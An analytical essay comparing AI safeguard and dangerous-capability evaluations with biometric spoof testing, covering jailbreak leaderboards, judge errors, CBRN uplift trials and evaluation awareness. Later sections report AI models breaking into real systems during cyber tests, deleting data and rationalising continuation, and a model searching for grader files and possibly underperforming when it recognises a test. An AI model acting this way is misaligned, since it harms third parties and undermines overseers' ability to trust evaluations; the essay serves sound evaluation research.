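FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less exact than its technical report. The announcement says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology. The announcement also says that a good result is "not a certificate of safety".

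### How it compares with iBeta's Level 1

FAR.AI's standard and iBeta's Level 1 both set a minimum bar based on attacks that are easy to obtain. FAR.AI's random search takes roughly as much time, money and expertise as iBeta allows its Level 1 testers, not counting the skill that went into building the toolkit. The 500 expert combinations are closer to iBeta's Level 2, where the tester has prior experience.

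The pass marks are very different. At iBeta's Level 1, a single successful attack fails the product. Under FAR.AI's standard, an attack can succeed on 53 of the 72 requests in a domain without counting as universal. The pass marks differ partly because success is harder to judge for AI models. iBeta can require zero successful attacks because it is clear whether the phone accepted the photo. With a zero limit, some AI models would fail because a judge wrongly counted an attack as successful.

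A more serious gap is that FAR.AI doesn't measure over-refusal, so a model that refused every request would meet its standard. iBeta avoids this problem by also capping wrongful rejections, at 15% for Level 1. Claude Fable 5's filters blocked all 360 of FAR.AI's harmful requests when the testers sent them undisguised. This was the right response, but it doesn't show how often the same filters block legitimate requests, such as a chemistry teacher's.

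FAR.AI reports results separately for each kind of harm, whereas a biometric laboratory counts errors for each species of fake. FAR.AI also estimates how much individual techniques contribute, but some of its published results identify the techniques only by number. NIST withheld the names of attacks for a similar reason, and the drawback is similar too. A company that knows which jailbreaks its users are trying can't look up how well a model resists them.

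FAR.AI's published results are more useful to buyers than iBeta's because FAR.AI names the models that did badly, whereas iBeta publicly lists only products that passed. But FAR.AI wrote the standard, chose the attacks and ran the test itself, while iBeta uses an outside method and is accredited. FAR.AI gave the developers its full report before publication so that they could correct errors, but that is a weaker check than an outside method and accreditation. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard for public procurement. If they did, they would probably want someone else to run the tests.

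### Attack success beside over-refusal

Anthropic has published both kinds of error rate for its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on a written set of rules about what the model may discuss. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

One of their experiments has almost exactly the form of a biometric test. They set the threshold of each filter so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and tested the filters on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak Anthropic's models. One type of filter, a linear probe, needs little compute and uses the model's internal activity instead of its text. Against the best version of this probe, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded at the 0.1%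 refusal rate. However, the attackers had not been working against this filter, and someone who could try again after each refusal would probably do better.

Anthropic paid people to look for universal jailbreaks in complete systems. It counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

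| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate filters for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
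| Production version: linear probe first, then a stronger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

These pairs are much more informative than either column alone. For example, the production version blocks slightly more customers than the two systems above it. Its main advantage over them is that it uses less computing power, about a fortieth of what the single filter uses.

The differences in the attack column are less certain than they look. The production version's rate is based on one discovery, so even if the queries were independent, the true rate could be as high as 2.4 per 100,000 at 95% confidence, which is above the previous generation's measured rate. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. As in biometric testing, the rate depends partly on the tester. None of the paid testers found an attack that got the third system to answer all eight questions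 in enough detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues highlight a drop in the refusal rate from 0.38%, reported in Anthropic's 2025 paper on the first classifiers, to 0.05%. In their table the previous generation's rate is only 0.073%, so much of the drop probably comes from a different version or threshold of the old system rather than the new design.

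A refusal rate of one in 2,000 can't be compared directly with iBeta's 15%, because the two have different denominators. Every customer of the bank goes through the face check, but very few of Claude's users ask about anything close to a chemical weapon, so the filter can easily approve nearly all of their requests. The wrongful refusals probably fall mainly on chemists, biologists and doctors, whose own refusal rate could be far higher. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. Some of the people refused must also have been real attackers, whom the system was right to refuse. A true equivalent of BPCER would need a set of requests that experts had confirmed as legitimate, including many on subjects close to the forbidden ones.

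### Grades by hazard and hours of effort

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, also divides its results by kind of harm. Its AILuminate benchmark grades models on a five-step scale. Its jailbreak test adds a "resilience gap" for each hazard, the difference between a model's results with and without attacks. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* recommends the gap as evidence for companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company could set a target for the gap, add protections such as input filters, and rerun the test.

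Safeguards are worth testing both with and without attacks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on direct harmful requests and on the same kinds of request with five jailbreak methods. The safety rankings changed substantially. Meta's Llama models had seemed robust, but their rates of harmful answers rose at least several-fold under attack, while Anthropic's Claude models remained robust and in some cases improved.

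But the gap can mislead a buyer who doesn't see the two rates behind it. A model that gives harmful answers to 20% of requests with or without a jailbreak has a gap of zero, while a much safer model that goes from 1% without a jailbreak to 5% with one has a gap of four percentage points. Like any pooled rate, a single grade for a hazard may also hide one technique that nearly always works.

AISI's approach is more like the biometric tests for injection attacks, which rate the effort a successful attack takes. In its written guidance, AISI asks developers to begin with a statement of requirements, which resembles the "security target" in the CEN-based draft. AISI leaves the scope to the developer, so two companies could both follow the guidance and test against quite different attackers.

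AISI reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to Davies, they succeeded against every system they tested, but the time they needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. An attack success rate could not have shown that progress, because the experts always succeeded. Davies also found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted jailbreaks, and he attributes the gains to engineering work on the safeguards. A buyer therefore can't assume that the newest or most capable model is the best protected.

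Hours of expert effort are only meaningful for comparable experts, and a buyer still needs to know how many hours would be enough. Developers rarely supply that number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. All of them got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many set thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurable condition. Without a pass mark set before testing, which biometric laboratories have, most AI developers can decide what a result means after they have seen it.

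### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Two tests of the same model can give opposite impressions. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. In mid-2026, the security company F5 scored the same model 65.35 on its own index and placed it "well down the board" (*CASI and ARS Leaderboards*). Both results may be right, since a model can resist the attacks in one test and fail against those in another, and the two organisations also score success differently.

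Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if both estimate the same quantity and both tests measure it accurately. They define that quantity with a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. They found that published studies often leave these parts vague.

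The number of tries is a common source of confusion. Although the name suggests a share of attacks, the rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attacker succeeded, and some testers allow many tries per request. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests, and each has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer on any one try.

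| Tries per request | Expected attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

The model and its safeguards are the same in every row, but a reader cannot convert one row's rate into another's without more information. For example, if five of the 100 requests always worked and the other 95 never did, the rate would be 5% no matter how many times the tester tried each one.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison. The paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one, and concluded that its own was more effective. But the new method had 392 tries at each request, while the older method had a single final try. For a request with only a 1% chance of success per try, 392 tries would succeed at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone, sending one of Meta's Llama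 2 models a set of harmful requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak, at a setting that makes answers more random. The success rate was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, although with a somewhat different judge.

Some of the requests in these tests are not harmful. The earlier study reported a success rate of over 80% for political requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules, but Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and found that only one clearly did. A biometric laboratory would make the same mistake if it counted some of its genuine volunteers as attackers.

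The judge can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true success rate is 50% for both models. For one model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. For the other, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each model, so its overall accuracy would not help a reader notice the problem.

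Something similar happened in a real test. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) made 225 attacks on each of two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The other company's model judged each set of answers, and one of the researchers then read every answer it had marked as a success.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
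| Success rate according to the AI judge | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Success rate after human checking | 45.8% | 0% |

The judge had often counted Claude's refusals as successful attacks because the refusals were neatly structured and followed the requested format. By the judge's figures, Claude appeared about two-thirds as vulnerable as GPT-4o, but the check found that the attacks had produced nothing usable from Claude.

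The human figures have their own weaknesses. One person made each decision once and kept no record of it, and nobody read the answers the judge had called failures, so the true rates could be higher. Riegler and colleagues also had other AI models grade the answers by a published scoring guide. The two graders that scored every answer put GPT-4o at 43% and 44%, and Claude at 5% and 12%, because the guide gives credit for partial help. These scores support the ranking but also show that the rate depends on how much help counts as harm.

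In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave four automated judges the same 596 answers and compared their verdicts with the majority view of three people. The attack success rates below follow from the accuracy figures he reports.

| Judge | Answers called harmful | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 270 | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 315 | 53% |
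| Phi-3.5-mini, a general model | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general model | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a general model | 18 | 3% |

The three general models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a stronger judge would probably do much better than 3%. But a developer that wanted a low number could get one by choosing its judge.

The more tries an attack gets at each request, the more a judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. With 50 tries per request, the tester would report an attack success rate of about 39%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which uses 6,642 human-labelled answers, finds evidence of this effect in a popular attack that can make up to 10,000 tries at a request. Common judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of those answers.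 That result overstates how bad they are in ordinary use, because another automated judge had already called every answer in the collection harmful, which left out the easy refusals.

Both *A Coin Flip for Safety* and Gao recommend checking the judge against human labels and multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people agree with. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test, this gives 53% × 0.835, or 44%, very close to the human figure. The correction barely changes the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, because nearly all of that judge's "harmful" verdicts were correct. But it missed more than four-fifths of the harmful answers, which a tester can discover only by having people read the answers it called safe.

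## Testing dangerous capabilities by threat actor

The biometric form fits dangerous-capability evaluations less well than it fits tests of safeguards, mainly because their results are harder to check. An evaluator who doubts a jailbreak judge can have people read the answers and count the judge's mistakes. Nobody can check in the same way whether a model is unable to help someone build a weapon, because only real attackers could show that.

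The error rate for legitimate users has no counterpart either. The model in a capability test is not a detector, so it doesn't sort attackers from customers and can't turn a customer away by mistake. (Over-refusal is an error of the safeguards, which the evaluator should switch off for this kind of test.)

Evaluators can still scope a capability test as precisely as a biometric one by specifying the threat actor, the harmful task, the stage of that task and the amount of elicitation. "The model can't help with biological weapons" is as vague as "the product stops fraud". A scoped claim, based on a test someone else could repeat, would be that people with one college course in biology, working alone for two days, wrote no better plans for a given stage with the model than with a search engine.

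### Missed capabilities and false alarms

In a capability evaluation, the evaluator may miss a dangerous capability that a real actor could get out of the model, and the developer may then publish a model that it can never recall. The evaluator may also raise a false alarm by reporting a capability that would not help anyone do harm. This may lead the developer to withhold a useful model or add filters that get in the way of honest scientists.

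To estimate how often they raise false alarms or miss dangerous capabilities, evaluators would need many models for which they already knew the right answer. A biometric laboratory knows which samples are attacks because it made the masks itself. For an AI model, the right answer is what real attackers would achieve with it, and such attacks are too rare to provide a rate. Evaluators also tend not to find out later whether they were right. If they find a dangerous capability and the developer adds safeguards, nobody learns whether the finding was a false alarm. If they find nothing, a lack of attacks afterward doesn't confirm the result, because it may only mean that nobody tried.

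The simplest partial substitute is a confidence interval. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of biology tasks. Half could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled a novice's chances or cut them by about three quarters. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can swing such a result.

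The trial also provides something close to a miss rate. Because so few people succeeded in either group, Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would have missed a doubling 64% of the time and a tripling 27% of the time. These figures account only for chance variation in the sample, not for the possibility that the participants, tasks or models were the wrong ones to test.

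Human baselines also help, because they show how a model's score compares with a person's. They used to offer reassurance too, since a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to be able to replace one. But METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so benchmarks alone can no longer rule out a risk. They can't confirm one either, because answering questions is only part of what an attacker would have to do.

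Evaluators can also repeat a test with stronger elicitation and see whether the score rises. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. On one biology task, Beam averaged 27.9% per attempt, but 51.6% when the evaluators counted only the best of three attempts. An attacker would get something like the higher score if they could tell a good answer from a bad one, and otherwise the lower. If the score stops rising as evaluators add attempts, tools and training, they have some reason to think they are near the model's limit, though a cleverer user may still get better results.

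### Describing the attacker

The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that evaluators describe the attacker by six attributes before they test an open-weight model. Each attribute has several tiers, and the table gives the lowest and highest.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
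|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into an existing product | Makes breakthroughs in what AI models can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the subject |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources only | Large facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
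| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Infrastructure has four tiers and each of the other attributes has five, so the table can describe 12,500 different attackers. No one could test them all, just as no laboratory could test every possible fake finger. But an evaluator who fills in the table has to state which attacker the test covered, and readers can easily spot a blank row. The tiers also affect how the test should be run. An attacker with months to spare can ask the model a question 100 times, so a test that allows five tries would suit only an attacker with less time.

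The taxonomy describes who attacks and with what resources. The evaluator still has to specify the harmful task and decide which results would be worrying.

Zhang also looked at how 12 developers described attackers in their safety policies as of April 2026. The start-up Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Zhang argues that two companies can therefore appear to measure the same risk while assuming quite different attackers, and that if they also compare their models with different baselines, they are measuring changes from different starting points.

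Some evidence suggests that how much a model helps an attacker (its "uplift") depends on who the attacker is. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a trial for AISI in which 157 people attempted hacking exercises, half of them with AI. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices but by only 5 among people with technical skills. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant, so this gap may be due to chance. The review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that the gap may be reversed in biology, where people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If uplift does depend on the attacker, a single figure cannot describe it for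 a given model.

### A rule for deciding

Amazon's policy names "a non-subject matter expert" as the attacker who might misuse its models for weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, turn that phrase into something a tester can check. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The researchers come from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, and their framework makes the evaluator specify three things:

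- **Participants.** Each weapon type has a minimum and maximum level of education. For biology, a participant must have completed at least one relevant college course but not a degree in the field. For nuclear weapons there is no minimum.
- **Threat scope.** The evaluator lists the stages of the attack and sets its scale, which for most scenarios is at least 100 casualties.
- **Uplift.** The evaluator measures how much the model improves a plan over what the same kind of person can do with public tools, such as a search engine.

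Gupta and colleagues applied this to an unreleased model with 527 participants. In most scenarios the participants had to imagine a lone attacker with $7,500. One group planned without the model, a second used it from the start, and a third planned without it and later revised their plans with its help. This let the researchers test whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. Experts who didn't know which plans involved AI scored them for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, among other measures.

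Under the decision rule, the model provides "material uplift" if at least one measure improves in both comparisons. Each improvement must be statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures, and equal to at least 10% of the measure's range. Only the radiological plans met this rule. Yet experts rated the model's instructions as good as an expert teacher's in 19% of cases for biology and 69% for chemistry. Apparently, a model can give expert-level instructions without giving a novice a measurably better plan than a search engine would.

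The rule is good at preventing false alarms, but it risks missing real capabilities. If the model's true effect on some measure were exactly 10% of the range, the observed difference would fall below 10% by chance about half the time, and the study would miss the effect even before anyone tested for significance. Requiring improvement in both comparisons adds to the problem, because a real attacker needs only the kind of planning that the model helps with. In at least one domain, Gupta and colleagues found that the model significantly helped with one kind of planning and significantly hurt the other.

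The scores are also predictions. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success cannot be checked against real outcomes.

After the study, Amazon trained the model against the radiological misuse it had found and updated its content filter. On a retest, the model no longer exceeded the limits, though it may still do so for someone who gets around the new safeguards.

### What a developer should report

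In the STREAM standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to answer about 20 questions, arranged in six groups, with enough detail for outsiders to judge the verdict. They do not set a verdict rule of their own.

| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat model, the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
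| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how the evaluators wrote and checked the grading criteria, who or what did the grading, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques used to get the most out of the model |
| Performance | Representative scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
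| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were, how they worked and how they scored, or a reason for having no such group and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would falsify it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any notable disagreements |

A developer may leave out details that would help attackers, as long as an independent body sees them and the report includes that body's statement. The first version covers only benchmarks, with preliminary guidance on studies with human participants, so trials like Amazon's mostly fall outside it.

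Gupta and colleagues report that the work on STREAM found no model report that satisfied the criteria. A report can fall short by omitting a single item, so this alone doesn't show how bad the reports were. McCaslin and colleagues complain more specifically that many reports omit basic facts about method, some rely on private tests with little documentation, and others alter a public test without properly explaining the change. OpenAI, for example, turned a multiple-choice biology test into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. That may well have improved the test, but outsiders can't interpret the scores unless they know exactly what changed.

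The question about falsification is perhaps the most useful one to ask a developer. Beam came first of 13 models on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, scoring 61% against an expert reference score of 31%, yet Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited". The rating means that Beam adds little to the risk from comparable open-weight models, which also beat the experts, and not that it knows little about dangerous biology. To judge the rating, a reader would need to know which score would have changed it.

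### Novices with and without AI

The clearest evidence that AI can help novices comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a digital study by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (a different Zhang from the one who led the taxonomy) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with AI models and working with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and typically did one task under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

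Across eight sets of tasks, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The abstract describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", and the biosecurity review repeats the figure, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The table gives some of the separate results.

| Task set | Internet only | With AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
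| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | No figure |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | No figure |

In the last row, AI made no clear difference. All participants received a published paper that described the method, so the models had less to add.

AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored only 25%. The novices evidently weren't getting the most out of the models, so an attacker who trusted the models more and copied their answers might have done better on that test.

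Zhang, Knight and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. That conclusion seems too strong, because at least one of the test sets excludes openly hazardous material. Many of the questions may therefore have looked like ordinary laboratory problems that a safeguard should let through.

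The study did not use the threat-actor taxonomy, but in its terms these attackers worked alone with public resources and had less than 24 hours for any one task. The results are good evidence about what such people can work out on a computer. They don't show what a trained biologist, a team or someone with six months could do, or whether any of them could make the answers work in a laboratory.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested the last of these questions and found no clear benefit. One explanation was that novices lacked manual skill, which no chatbot could supply. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the notebooks and chat records for one of the tasks. The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as having chosen the right materials, but only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method.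 Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice about a step that participants could complete entirely on a computer, and newer models no longer make several of those mistakes. A finding of "no uplift" therefore needs a model version and a date, much as iBeta's letters need a software version.

Keeping such findings up to date is difficult. METR reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out during it. Trials of expert teams would be harder still, because experts are harder to recruit and success in novel research is harder to define.

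Reflection AI ran a much smaller study before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Reflection AI acknowledges that the study is too small for statistical significance, but concludes that neither model materially helps novices.

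The study can't support that conclusion because it had no participants working without AI. The low scores are also weak reassurance. If one of ten Beam users makes some progress, the true share could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. The results also cover only people with no scientific training, most of whom would probably not meet Amazon's minimum for a biology participant.

### When the model recognises the test

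A face detector treats a tester's mask the same as a fraudster's, unless the vendor has rigged it, as Volkswagen rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. An AI model may behave differently in a test even if nobody designed it to. If it responds more cautiously or performs below its ability, the evaluator could miss a capability that a real attacker would find.

Models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked models to sort records of conversations into tests and real use, and the leading models scored well above chance. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Making tasks more realistic may not prevent this, because some models labelled a record a test whenever it contained an explicit sign of one, even if the task itself looked real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity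 of six models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Neither result shows that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal sense of being in a test. This changed how safely the models behaved, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another experiment, researchers added or removed remarks about being in a test from the models' written reasoning, which had at most a small effect on their answers. Both findings can be right. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (November 2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting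 on it. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so an evaluator can't rule out the problem by searching the model's reasoning for the word "test".

Most of this research concerns whether models behave safely, so it doesn't show how many points a capability score might lose. There is one hint in Beam's biology tests, during which it searched its working environment for files that might contain graders or expected answers and found nothing useful. On the task where it averaged 27.9%, it often wrote its answers to fit wrong guesses about what the evaluators would check, and those answers earned little or no credit. Its low average may therefore partly reflect those guesses and understate what it could do for an attacker.

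Researchers can get closer to a true miss rate by training a model to have a known hidden trait and checking whether an evaluation detects it. Such a model is called a model organism. As with a mask in a biometric test, the tester knows the right answer beforehand. But a miss rate for planted traits may not apply to traits that arise by accident, which could be easier or harder to find.

At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a leading model's alignment, meaning whether it would pursue aims its developers didn't intend. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* both describe the case. A favourable score with a footnote would have been easier to publish, but many readers would have missed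 the footnote.

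## Should AI evaluations copy the biometric model?

Biometric testing lets outsiders check a named attack, a count of failures and a limit that the scheme set in advance. The argument for testing AI in the same way depends on six premises.

1. Evaluators can list the relevant attacks before they test.
2. The harm comes through an attacker.
3. The share of attacks that succeed measures the danger.
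4. The product that people use stays the same as the one tested.
5. Independent laboratories can run the tests.
6. Publishing attack classes and pass marks does not mainly teach developers to pass the test.

These six premises are reconstructed from how biometric schemes work and don't come from any one advocate. If all six hold, an AI developer could get a certificate much like iProov's. If some fail, scoped tests may still be worth running, but a pass would support a weaker conclusion.

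### Listing the attacks beforehand

An attacker can do many more things with language than with a camera. FAR.AI's 67 techniques combine into more than 100 million attacks, and Timm and colleagues say that this list is not exhaustive. New techniques keep appearing, so a model could pass a test in July and be broken in August by a technique that nobody had listed.

But biometric attacks are open-ended too, with tens of thousands of possible fake fingers. Laboratories deal with this by recording which kinds of fake they tried and limiting the result to those. AI evaluators could do the same.

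A list of attacks is more useful if results on it predict results on other attacks, and some evidence suggests they do. FAR.AI's experienced tester found universal jailbreaks far more often than the random search did, but mostly for the same models and domains. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, the two searches' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that expert guidance makes attacks more effective against weak points that random search already exposes. However, both searches used the same toolkit, so the correlation can't show how a model would do against a technique outside it.

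Although the two fields' techniques differ only in degree, the harms that can follow a successful attack differ in kind. An impostor who beats the bank's face check gains one thing, acceptance as somebody else. A person who beats a language model's safeguards might get help with a weapon, a computer intrusion or a fraud, and the possibilities grow as models acquire new skills. AI evaluators therefore have to list harms as well as attacks, and the biometric standards offer no method for listing harms.

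### Harm without an attacker

A biometric threat model always includes a person who wants to deceive the system. In 2026, AI models under test broke into real computer systems that nobody had meant them to attack.

Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 covers four such incidents, all during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. As is standard for these tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have.

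- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning it repeatedly called the environment a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the fictional target had the same name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
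- **An internal research model** decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth.

Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and treated them as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault, because they had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

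日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports a similar case at OpenAI in July. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AISI, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

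In every case the model was taking part in a cybersecurity test, so the incidents are poor evidence about ordinary use, where Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely. But a table of attack success rates for each type of malicious user would not have covered these incidents.

A defender of the biometric form could reply that safeguards built to stop attackers also stop some harm that no attacker caused. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, so testing those classifiers against hackers would have been somewhat informative about these incidents too. But the models in all three were running without the classifiers, and the test would not have covered that situation.

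Evaluators could also name the model as the attacker and count how often it oversteps. Anthropic did something like this after the incidents, by building a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These figures resemble error rates for a single attack species but are harder to interpret, because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. Nobody knows how often they would do the same on the real internet.

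The tester also has to anticipate the situation. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Its pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours and expects that other gaps remain.

The premise therefore holds for misuse but not for AI risk in general. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, covers some models that only staff use, because of the risk that something circumvents the company's oversight.

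### From a failure rate to a danger

FIDO's limit for face verification allows up to 7% of attacks with one species to succeed, but an attacker who fails once can try again. The formula for repeated jailbreak attempts applies here too. If the tries are independent and each has a 7% chance of success, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. At 1% per try, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

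| Chance per try | 5 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 30% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% | 9.5% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a mask that fails once will always fail, the fraudster's chance of success stays at 7% however many times they try it. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the figures in the table.

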